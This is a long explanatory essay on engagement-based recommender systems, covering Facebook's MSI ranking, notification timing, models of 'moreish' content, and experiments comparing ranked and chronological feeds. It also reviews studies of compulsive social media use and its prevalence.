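Models learn what to show, but people still choose the weights, the buttons and whether the next video plays automatically. Companies usually make these choices with A/B tests, randomised experiments that compare a new version of the product with the old one. Facebook ran three tests of MSI on a subset of users before launching it, according to a company spokeswoman quoted by Metz.

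Tests that compare ranked feeds with unranked ones help explain why platforms rank by engagement. Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that people with ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep using it over the long run. A team that proposed a feed in date order would have to defend worse results on both measures.

On a large platform, an A/B test can detect very small differences in use. If daily use averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a test with a million users in each group can detect a change of about five seconds a day. Fifty changes that each raised use by 0.5% would together raise it by 28%, if the gains lasted and compounded. Each of the fifty teams could honestly say that its own change was trivial, and no one would have proposed the total increase.

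A test can only reveal effects on what the company measures. If a new autoplay setting adds four minutes of viewing and takes away four minutes of sleep, the dashboard will show only the viewing. The choice of measure can also change the verdict. The MSI documents consistently show that the change increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a 2019 note that Metz describes lists time spent viewing News Feeds among the measures that rose. A company judging the change only by time spent might have reached opposite conclusions from those two accounts.

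### Choosing when to notify

Ranking can influence people only while they have the app open. Notifications bring people back, and Moehring and colleagues include notifications among the features that recommender systems control. The system has to choose when to send a notification as well as what to put in it, and sometimes the best choice may be to send nothing.

A simple system would send notifications when the user is most likely to tap on them. That wastes many of them on people who were about to open the app anyway. A better way to raise use is to estimate how much difference the notification would make:

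gain = (chance of a visit if notified − chance of a visit if not) − cost of annoying the user

Suppose a woman usually opens an app after dinner. At 8 p.m. there is an 80% chance that she will open it without a notification and an 82% chance with one. At 11.30 p.m. the chances are 10% and 30%. A notification therefore adds an average of 0.02 visits at 8 p.m. and 0.20 at 11.30 p.m. If each notification also carries a 0.1% risk that she will turn notifications off, and the company would then lose 100 future visits, the average loss is 0.10 visits. The net change is −0.08 visits at 8 p.m. and +0.10 at 11.30 p.m., so the system notifies her at bedtime but not after dinner.

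These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is general. A notification makes the most difference when the person would otherwise be doing something else, such as sleeping or working. The system can find those moments using only a record of when she has opened the app, with and without a notification. It would also learn to avoid bedtime if late notifications often enough led her to turn notifications off. Her tiredness the next morning would affect the calculation only if it changed how she used the app, or if the company chose to measure it and count it as a harm.

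### How harmful patterns get selected

This process can produce harm without anyone intending it. Creators and product teams keep trying new things, ranking and testing favour whatever raises engagement, and other people copy what works. A harmful pattern that raises engagement will therefore spread in the same way as a harmless one.

Facebook's experience with MSI is the best-documented case. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the publisher's most divisive posts were doing best. He pointed to a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Facebook's points system gave long comments the same credit whether they were furious or kind. One Polish political party estimated that the switch to MSI had shifted its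 posts from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative.

BuzzFeed and the parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, and politics may have been getting angrier anyway. A Facebook spokesman said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage because it earned comments and reactions. Their finding is evidence about optimisation, since the weights applied to everyone. It doesn't show how much worse Facebook made things by using personal predictions to send angry posts to the users most likely to respond.

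Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that, wherever Facebook drew the line on acceptable content, posts got more engagement as they approached it. He called this a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues reject the word "natural", because ranking by engagement gives creators a reason to move towards the line. Both explanations may be partly right, since people could be drawn to shocking posts on any platform and ranking could still lead creators to make more of them.

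Mistakes can have similar effects. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that in July X fixed a fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people didn't follow and contributed to the site's hostile atmosphere.

Once staff know about a harmful pattern, leaving the formula unchanged is a choice. If they can predict a harm, they can include it in the score. Moehring and colleagues note that some platforms already predict how users would answer a survey question about an item. In the example of the two videos, the platform could ask people whether they regretted watching and give predicted regret a weight of −12. If the first user had a 5% chance of regretting the clip and no chance of regretting the tutorial, the clip would lose 0.60 points and fall to 0.70. The tutorial would win with 0.80, and the platform would get fewer comments.

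Facebook made several repairs of this kind. Part of the MSI formula boosted posts that were likely to draw shares or comments further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Later that year, it planned to cut the value of an "angry" reaction from 1.5 points to zero. X has tried something similar. Mick found that X now labels posts that bait users into replying, sharing or clicking, and that, by X's description, such a post earns no points for the response it seeks. He could not confirm from the public code that X had turned on the final switch.

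Ranking systems are harder to repair when the repair reduces engagement. Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, wanted to remove the reshare boost more widely. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The team could therefore remove a harmful pattern only if doing so had little effect on MSI, the measure that had led the system to favour the pattern. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking in the News Feed, said the company had decided that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

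## Why more engagement need not mean users are better off

Ranking by engagement rests on the assumption that what people choose shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. If someone watches twelve videos about sourdough, she presumably likes sourdough. The assumption is often right. Engineers who rely on it do not have to decide what is good for people, and it is easy to apply because platforms already record behaviour.

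More engagement need not mean users are better off if they do more of something than they would choose on reflection. In a hypothetical example with two feeds, each minute a user watches gives her some value but takes away one unit of value she would have got from something else, such as sleep.

| | Minutes | Value to the user | Cost of her time | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed X | 20 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
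| Feed Y | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

Y does better than X on a test that compares minutes. It might also do better on a survey asking how much people got out of their visit, because 40 is more than 30 and people may forget to subtract the time they spent. Y adds 10 units of value over X but takes 30 more minutes. The example doesn't explain why she keeps watching once the feed has stopped being worth her time.

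### A model of a divided user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why more engagement need not mean users are better off by modelling each user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen, while the other is reflective and looks ahead. The model treats the reflective one's preferences as the user's real ones. It also assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay, like a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it.

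The user sees one item after another. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to her impulsive side and she moves on to the next without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise her reflective side decides. Her reflective side gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q, which they call the span. W is the value she could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

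A visit therefore has two phases. At first she wants to be there, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but her impulsive side keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding up the phases gives:

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user's reflective side also decides whether to open the app, anticipating what her impulsive side will do. If a visit would leave her worse off, she stays away.

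With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she wants ten items on average and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement peaks when p is about 0.91. At that level, the user views 20 items and gains nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. The company would see her use climb steadily until she suddenly quit.

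Now suppose the company instead makes the feed more interesting, with p at 0 and q at 0.95. She again views 20 items, but this time she gains 20 units. The company can't use the length of her visits to tell the two cases apart.

Moreish content can also be good. If v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 to 1, her viewing and her welfare increase together until p is about 0.68, when she views 12 items. Beyond that, her viewing keeps increasing but her welfare falls. A company that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.95, when she would view nearly 30 items and her welfare would be zero.

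Viewing time can be a misleading measure of benefit to the user even when nobody acts on impulse. Imagine a cookery series that takes an average of ten videos to teach a dish, with each video worth 1.5 to the user, and a rival that takes four videos worth 3 each. If each video takes up time worth 1 to her, she gains 5 from the first series and 8 from the second, but she watches more videos of the first. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it is either more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item.

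By the same reasoning, engagement does track welfare when no content is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. People then stay longer mainly because they are still interested. For example, suppose that an item's moreishness p never exceeds 0.05, its value v stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed for the user would hold her for ten items. Choosing the most engaging feed instead then lowers her welfare by at most about 1.1 units out of roughly 10.

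The model simplifies by assuming that using the app doesn't change the user's tastes or habits, and that she correctly predicts how a visit will turn out on average. A user who could do that would never open Feed Y, so Y can keep her only if she underestimates how long she will stay or has some other reason to be there. The model also doesn't show how moreish any real platform is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company could find out by checking whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit, or by inserting a suggested break. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

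### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's ranking system would show users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

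Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones, which on a bell curve would take a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. So the ranking increased use but did little to give users more of what they said they wanted.

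Anger probably explains some of the gap. Ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. Readers also felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27 standard deviations, and a little happier, by 0.12, so the ranking seems to have favoured strong feelings in general. It also picked tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and these made readers think worse of those opponents.

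The team then built a third feed for each person from the ten or so tweets they had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, which also made the feed more one-sided. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

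The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the company has since rebuilt its ranking. Unlike the chronological feed it was compared with, the ranked feed also used a profile of the user, favoured posts that get reactions and brought in strangers' posts. The audit is still good evidence that Twitter's engagement ranking served its users' stated wishes poorly on politics, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to the profile.

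### Experiments that change the feed

In a 2023 experiment, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. Fortune (2023) reported that they spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

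The chronological feed had more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though on Facebook it had less uncivil language. Political attitudes did not change significantly. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in how people felt about the opposing party compared with their own, so any average effect on that measure during the study was probably small.

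Meta could read the fall in use as proof that people prefer ranked feeds. A critic could reply that ranked feeds are harder to stop using. People would be expected to leave a dull feed for TikTok under either explanation, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the same drop in viewing could mean that users lost something valuable or escaped something they didn't want. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* also disputes what the experiment compared. It objects that Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election to suppress false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not take this into account. The ranked feed in the study may therefore have shown less misinformation than usual.

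A newer experiment on X measured well-being as well as use. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on well-being.

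These results weigh against large effects on well-being in either direction. The reported figures make it unlikely that people who switched the ranking off improved by more than about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The group that switched it on was much smaller, at about 1,200 including its controls, and its data are compatible with a harm of up to about 0.1 standard deviations. The study found no sign that these users gained anything from the ranked feed, as they should have if more engagement made people better off.

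Gauthier and colleagues also found that users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have held 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Their views on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off changed neither views nor follows. A chronological feed is therefore an imperfect record of what someone would have chosen without an algorithm, because earlier recommendations may have led them to follow half the accounts in it. The same problem affects the baseline in Milli and colleagues' audit.

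Other researchers have kept the feed ranked but changed what the ranking favours. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those people felt about the other party. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a larger redesign on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third held back toxic posts and very prolific posters while favouring constructive discussion.

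*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) compared a chronological feed, an engagement feed and a redesigned feed on Bluesky. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. According to the study's supplement, the system first found posts that each user was likely to engage with, then ordered them by the rule for that user's group. The redesigned feed could therefore use what the system knew about a user without putting the most engaging posts first. Comparing it with the engagement feed gives better evidence about the goal of ranking than a comparison with the chronological feed, which removes both the goal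 and the profile.

The study is weaker evidence about whether such a feed could survive commercially. Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so those who were bored could not simply stop using it. The researchers measured enjoyment by asking people how far they agreed with four statements, such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky." One of the four was about whether they intended to keep using it after the study, which may not predict what they did.

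### Desires that people stand behind

Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective half of the user, but a sceptic could ask why that half should count as the real one. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason. People have desires about their own desires, as a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt argued that a person makes some desires more truly her own by identifying with them, and that she is in a sense estranged from herself when she acts against them.

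Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems frustrate the desires people endorse because the behavioural signals they learn from carry little information about endorsement. Watching a video to the end shows that someone wanted to watch it at that moment, but not whether she is glad to have that interest or has been trying for a month to get rid of it. If the system responds in both cases by recommending more videos like it, it will strengthen the unwanted interest as readily as the welcome one.

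The endorsed-desire argument does not support a general rule that less use is better. Someone who wants to spend Friday night on TikTok watching strangers restore old furniture, and is content to be a person who does that, has no conflict for the app to exploit. Another person might resent watching for even ten minutes.

Brown acknowledges a difficulty with relying on people's endorsed desires, which is that people don't have a complete list of them. Psychologists have found that some preferences form only when someone asks about them. Brown imagines a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. Recommendations can prompt the same kind of discovery, and he argues that they sometimes help people understand themselves. Amy Russell's ADHD diagnosis may be an example, although her TikTok feed then stayed on the subject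 when she wanted to move on.

A desire that a user endorses can still harm others. Some of Milli and colleagues' participants may have fully endorsed their wish to read attacks on their opponents. A feed that gave them those attacks would respect their autonomy but could be bad for the country.

### Can surveys do any better?

Defenders of engagement can point out that what people say they want is unreliable too. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants documentaries because she would like to be the sort of person who watches them, and then never watch one. Milli and colleagues could not rule out that their participants had tired of answering questions about some 20 tweets. A platform may also record thousands of actions for every survey answer it gets, so it can't learn each person's wishes from surveys alone.

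Surveys have flaws too, so replacing clicks with surveys wouldn't solve the problem, but those flaws don't make revealed preference any more reliable. The two measures also tend to go wrong for different reasons. Impulse distorts what people watch, while vanity and forgetfulness distort what they report. When both measures favour a change, a company therefore has fairly good grounds to think that users benefit. When people use a feed more but rate it worse, as with political tweets on Twitter, the company has reason to investigate before counting the extra minutes as a success. Researchers can also study choices people make in advance, such as paying to limit their own use, which are neither survey answers nor impulses.

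The stronger defence is that nobody has to use these products, so if a feed made people worse off, they would leave and the company would lose money.

The risk that users will leave limits how far a company can reduce the value of its product to them, but only loosely. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users leave only when a visit is worth less to them than staying away. A company can therefore remove nearly all the benefit of its product before any departures warn it. Real users probably react more slowly than those in the model. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 76% of participants had been using X's ranked feed, which was the default, and some of them had probably never compared it with the alternative. People who do leave one feed may end up on another that works the same way, as Guess and colleagues' participants did when they moved to TikTok and YouTube.

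People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students carried on using it. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the logic of revealed preference, the apps were worth that much to them. But the average student was also willing to pay $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for the same deal on Instagram. The researchers attached real payments to these choices, which gave students a reason to answer truthfully.

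The two sets of figures are consistent if much of the $59 is compensation for being left out. A student who leaves alone misses the jokes, invitations and gossip, but she would miss much less if everybody else left too. She can therefore use TikTok every day, refuse to give it up for $50 and still wish it did not exist. Nobody could tell that she wishes this from any measure of her engagement or from the fact that she hasn't left.

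This trap can arise without psychological profiles. A social network with a plain chronological feed could create it if all of a student's friends used it, and students may be more exposed to it than older people, whose friends are more scattered. But optimisation could make it worse, because keeping one student on the app for longer gives the others more to miss when they are away.

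## How use becomes compulsive

Kleinberg and colleagues' model uses a single number for how hard a feed is to stop watching, without specifying what makes it hard to stop. Critics often explain the difficulty by comparing apps to slot machines. This comparison lumps together several mechanisms, including unpredictable rewards, habits, endless feeds and notifications. The evidence from people using real products is much stronger for some of these than for others.

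### Unpredictable rewards

The psychologist B. F. Skinner put animals in boxes where pressing a lever could deliver food. When the food came unpredictably, they pressed the lever persistently and carried on long after the food had stopped. Slot machines also reward people unpredictably, and so does an app if opening it might reveal a dozen new likes or none. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, reproduce an earlier list of eleven attention-capturing designs that includes "casino pull-to-refresh".

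Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested part of the comparison with animals that press a lever for food. They used over a million posts by about 4,000 people, half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. They treated each post as a lever press and the likes it received as the food.

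Their model comes from research on how fast animals work for rewards. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. In a simple version of the theory, a user who waits τ days between posts pays an effort cost of C/τ and misses out on R × τ likes, where R is the number of likes a day she has learned to expect. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R)

If C is 4 and she expects one like a day, she should post every two days. If she comes to expect four a day, she should post daily.

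For about 70% of the Instagram users, the full model, in which people update their expectations after every post, described the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate. When expected rewards were high, Instagram users waited about 18% (roughly eight hours) less between posts. On the men's fashion forum the difference was 8%. Something else, such as a holiday, could have increased both the likes and the posting, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each meme got. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each earned 0 to 9 likes than when each earned 10 to 19.

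This is good evidence that likes influence how often people post, but it doesn't show that unpredictability makes their use compulsive. The likes in the experiment were equally unpredictable in both conditions, and only the average number changed. To test the slot machine comparison, researchers would have to keep the average the same and vary the predictability, for example by giving some people exactly five likes every time and others anything from zero to ten.

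Responding to rewards isn't compulsive in itself. A market trader who opens her stall more often when business is good has also learned from rewards. Lindström and colleagues accept that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive. They also studied posting, but someone who watches 300 videos a day may never post.

### Habits and cues

A habit is an action that someone has repeated so often in a particular situation that the situation triggers it. For example, a commuter may open Instagram whenever she sits down on the bus, whether or not she wants to see anything. Rewards help to build a habit, but it can continue after the rewards stop.

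*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of posting using data from 2,696 Twitter users. The best ones combined reward learning with habit, defined as a tendency to keep posting at a similar pace regardless of likes. These combined models also fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Reward learning still mattered, since people posted sooner after getting more likes than expected. Frequent posters relied more on habit, but the correlation was only about 0.11. The researchers found no relationship between reliance on habit and scores on a happiness questionnaire.

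If the most frequent posters act partly from habit, the comparison to a slot machine fits them poorly, because smaller rewards would do less to reduce their posting. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface might influence these users more than changing their rewards.

However, the model's only evidence of a habit is steady posting. A baker who tweets a picture of her bread every morning would look habitual, even if she does it deliberately to bring in customers. The model also contains no information about cues. Turner and colleagues cite earlier research that comes closer to testing them. It found that changes of context disrupted habitual users' posting.

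### Nowhere obvious to stop

Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user approaches the bottom of a feed, and autoplay starts the next video when the last one ends. Without these features, the user would have to do something to continue. Because autoplay continues until she stops it, she keeps watching if she is too tired or absorbed to decide.

Designs that prolong use are common. Chen and colleagues posed as European teenagers on 17 very large platforms and recorded 583 instances. They sorted these into designs that pressure, entice, trap or lull users into carrying on. Social media platforms used twice as many as the other platforms, which included shops and reference sites. But a count of designs doesn't measure how many minutes each one adds, or how many of those minutes people regret.

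A Facebook study gives some evidence about where people who struggle to control their use spend their time. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers to four weeks of usage records. They counted someone's use as problematic if she reported both of the following:

- **Serious harm:** Facebook hurt her relationships "very much" or her work or study "greatly", cost her sleep "very often" or "always", or had a "very negative" impact on her life.
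- **Poor control or preoccupation:** she had little or no control over her time on Facebook, or was very concerned about missing posts if she didn't log in often enough.

Compulsive use of Facebook in 2018 seems to have involved much more than endless scrolling. Users with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook overall than similar users without it, and roughly 12% more time in the News Feed. The feed's share of their time was therefore 7.7% smaller, whereas a larger share would be expected if scrolling were the main problem. They also spent no greater share of their time on videos. These findings may not apply to TikTok, where the endless feed is most of the product.

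### Other people and notifications

The users with problematic use spent more of their time on profiles and sent 62.7% more messages. They were also more likely to send more messages than they received. Unlike leaving a slot machine, leaving an app may upset a friend whose message goes unanswered. Bursztyn and colleagues' study of students showed that people may also stay on an app because their friends do.

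The evidence that obligation drives compulsive use is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that people with problematic use responded to a larger share of their notifications, particularly replies to their own comments. But they didn't respond faster, as they might have if they felt pressure to be constantly available. The study can't show that fear of missing out leads to problematic use, because its definition of problematic use included concern about missing posts.

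Notifications can act as cues for a habit, and people with problematic use received 27.4% more of them. The notifications may have drawn these people back to Facebook, or they may have received more because they were more active. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of notes on a later survey, makes a similar point about people who follow more groups. A survey can't settle whether notifications contribute to problematic use, but randomly switching them off for some users would help to do so.

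### What personalisation adds

Infinite scroll works the same way for everyone, but a recommender system can choose what each person sees when she scrolls, as if a slot machine changed its symbols and odds for each player. As the bedtime example showed, it can also learn when a notification will bring her back.

The lack of a stopping point can also matter more when a feed is personalised. Suppose that users of an ordinary feed have a 90% chance of watching another clip after each one, and that personalisation raises this to 95%. The table shows how many clips they watch on average with each feed, and what happens if the app pauses after every tenth clip and half of those still watching leave at each pause.

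| Feed | No pauses | Pause every ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 10 | 7.9 |
| Personalised | 20 | 11.5 |

In this invented example, removing the pauses adds about two clips to the ordinary feed but more than eight to the personalised one. A test of infinite scroll on a dull feed could therefore greatly underestimate its effect on TikTok.

A system that maximises viewing will probably make compulsive use worse. Guess and colleagues' experiment with chronological feeds can't show by how much, because it measured time spent rather than failed attempts to stop.

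### An experiment on self-control

Some teenagers give their passwords to friends to lock themselves out of apps, according to research that Chen and colleagues review. These teenagers expect to use the apps more than they now want to, which is a self-control problem. Economists can measure such problems by offering people a way to limit their future use and seeing whether they accept.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use, and recorded screen time with an app installed on participants' Android phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

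The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less. For three weeks, the bonus paid $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150. This came to about $2.50 per hour given up. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began, so they could see whether participants prepared for it.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
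|---|---|
| Before payments began | −5 minutes |
| During payments | −56 minutes |
| Just after payments ended | −19 minutes |
| The following three weeks | −12 minutes |

The 56-minute fall was 39% of the comparison group's use. People therefore valued a large part of their use at less than $2.50 an hour. They also continued to use the apps less after the financial incentive ended, which suggests that using them had been habit-forming. The experiment doesn't show what kind of habit it was. People may have lost an automatic response to a cue, or they may have found other ways to spend an evening or let some online friendships lapse.

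Participants predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. The researchers calculated that someone who took full account of this would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut theirs by only 5 minutes, mostly soon after hearing about the bonus rather than as the payments approached. They seem to have known that they were forming habits but largely ignored it when deciding what to do.

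Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one on impulse. Most people could postpone a limit, but many of them had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes before using the app again.

Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use in the final three weeks. The tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of this time moved to other apps on the same phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone who already used her phone as much as she wanted would have little reason to do.

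Without a bonus or limits, people also used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use and would pay them for accurate predictions. Both the bonus and the limits reduced scores on a questionnaire about smartphone addiction symptoms by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The effects on the study's overall survey index were two to three times larger among people who had reported more symptoms at the start.

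### From 22 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, about twice the effect they measured with the limits. The difference comes from their model of habit.

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assumed that the limits completely removed temptation, so they took this reduction as the direct effect of temptation on use. Since the bonus of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes, a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to a price of about $1.09 an hour. In the model, a tax at that rate would reduce use to the level people would choose in advance.

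The researchers then used the bonus to estimate habit. The reduction fell from 56 minutes during the payments to 19 afterwards, so about 0.34 of each minute's change carried over to the next three weeks. According to the model, a further 0.10 carries over to the three weeks after that, then 0.03, and so on, for a total of 0.49. A lasting increase of one minute in daily use therefore eventually adds 0.49 minutes through habit. That extra time strengthens the habit in turn, which gives

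24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31%. Without the habit calculation, the answer would be 16%.

The effect of the limits shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week of the experiment, whereas under the model it should have grown as old habits faded. This counts against the larger figure. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits do respond differently, using the bonus to scale up the effect of the limits may be wrong.

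Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People could postpone their limits, so the tool may have left some temptation in place. The model also leaves out the possibility that one person's use encourages her friends to use the apps more. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger effects, as did adjusting the sample to look more like the American population.

People vary widely around this average. In the model, removing self-control problems would save less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The lost time is worth only about 22 cents per person per day, because people placed a low value on much of their use.

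The researchers' policy brief, *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, now puts the share at "about one-third", but it relies on the same experiment, which took place early in the pandemic and covered six apps, including web browsers but not TikTok. The experiment didn't vary how personalised the feeds were, so it is evidence of self-control problems with these apps in general, not of harm from profiling.

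### How many people use social media compulsively

Cheng and colleagues estimated that 3.1% of American Facebook users had problematic use, as they defined it, in 2018. The researchers, who worked for Facebook, called this an upper bound because many definitions require more symptoms, but their own definition still leaves out some compulsive use. For example, it would not count someone who broke her own time limit every night but lost sleep only "sometimes" and reported no other serious harm. On a platform with 200 million users, 3.1% is 6.2 million people.

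Small changes in the threshold can greatly change estimates of how many people use compulsively. At the start of the "Digital Addiction" experiment, 41% of participants said they often or always had at least one of nine symptoms associated with more severe addiction, such as distress without their phone, but on average only 11% reported each symptom. The wording of questions also affects estimates. Meta warned that its later survey might overstate the problem because it asked how often people found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, which presumes that they sometimes do.

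More recent figures vary widely for similar reasons. *ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Austrian report on addictive design, cites a World Health Organization study of adolescents in Europe and a survey of Austrian students aged 15 and 16. In the United States, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 adult Instagram users whether they felt addicted and measured their symptoms (Nature Asia, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). Science Media Centre Spain (2025) reported the percentages.

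| People surveyed | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American Facebook users, 2018 (Cheng and colleagues) | Serious harm with poor control or preoccupation | 3.1% |
| American Instagram users (Science Media Centre Spain) | Believing they are addicted | 18% |
| The same Instagram users | Meeting the criteria on an addiction scale | 2% |
| Adolescents in Europe, 2022 (Wiesböck and colleagues) | Problematic social media use | 11% |
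| Austrian students, 2024 (Wiesböck and colleagues) | Signs of problematic use | 10% |
| The same Austrian students | Feeling they spend too much time on social media | Nearly 80% |

The figure for European adolescents was about four percentage points higher than in 2018. It isn't directly comparable with the 3.1% for Facebook, because the studies differed in their questions and age groups. Age probably explains some of the gap, since Facebook users under 25 were almost twice as likely as older ones to report problematic use.

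### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Neither of the two main manuals for classifying mental disorders lists social media addiction, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. Researchers usually borrow criteria from other addictions, such as withdrawal, loss of control and tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect). Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because experts have not agreed on how to diagnose the condition.

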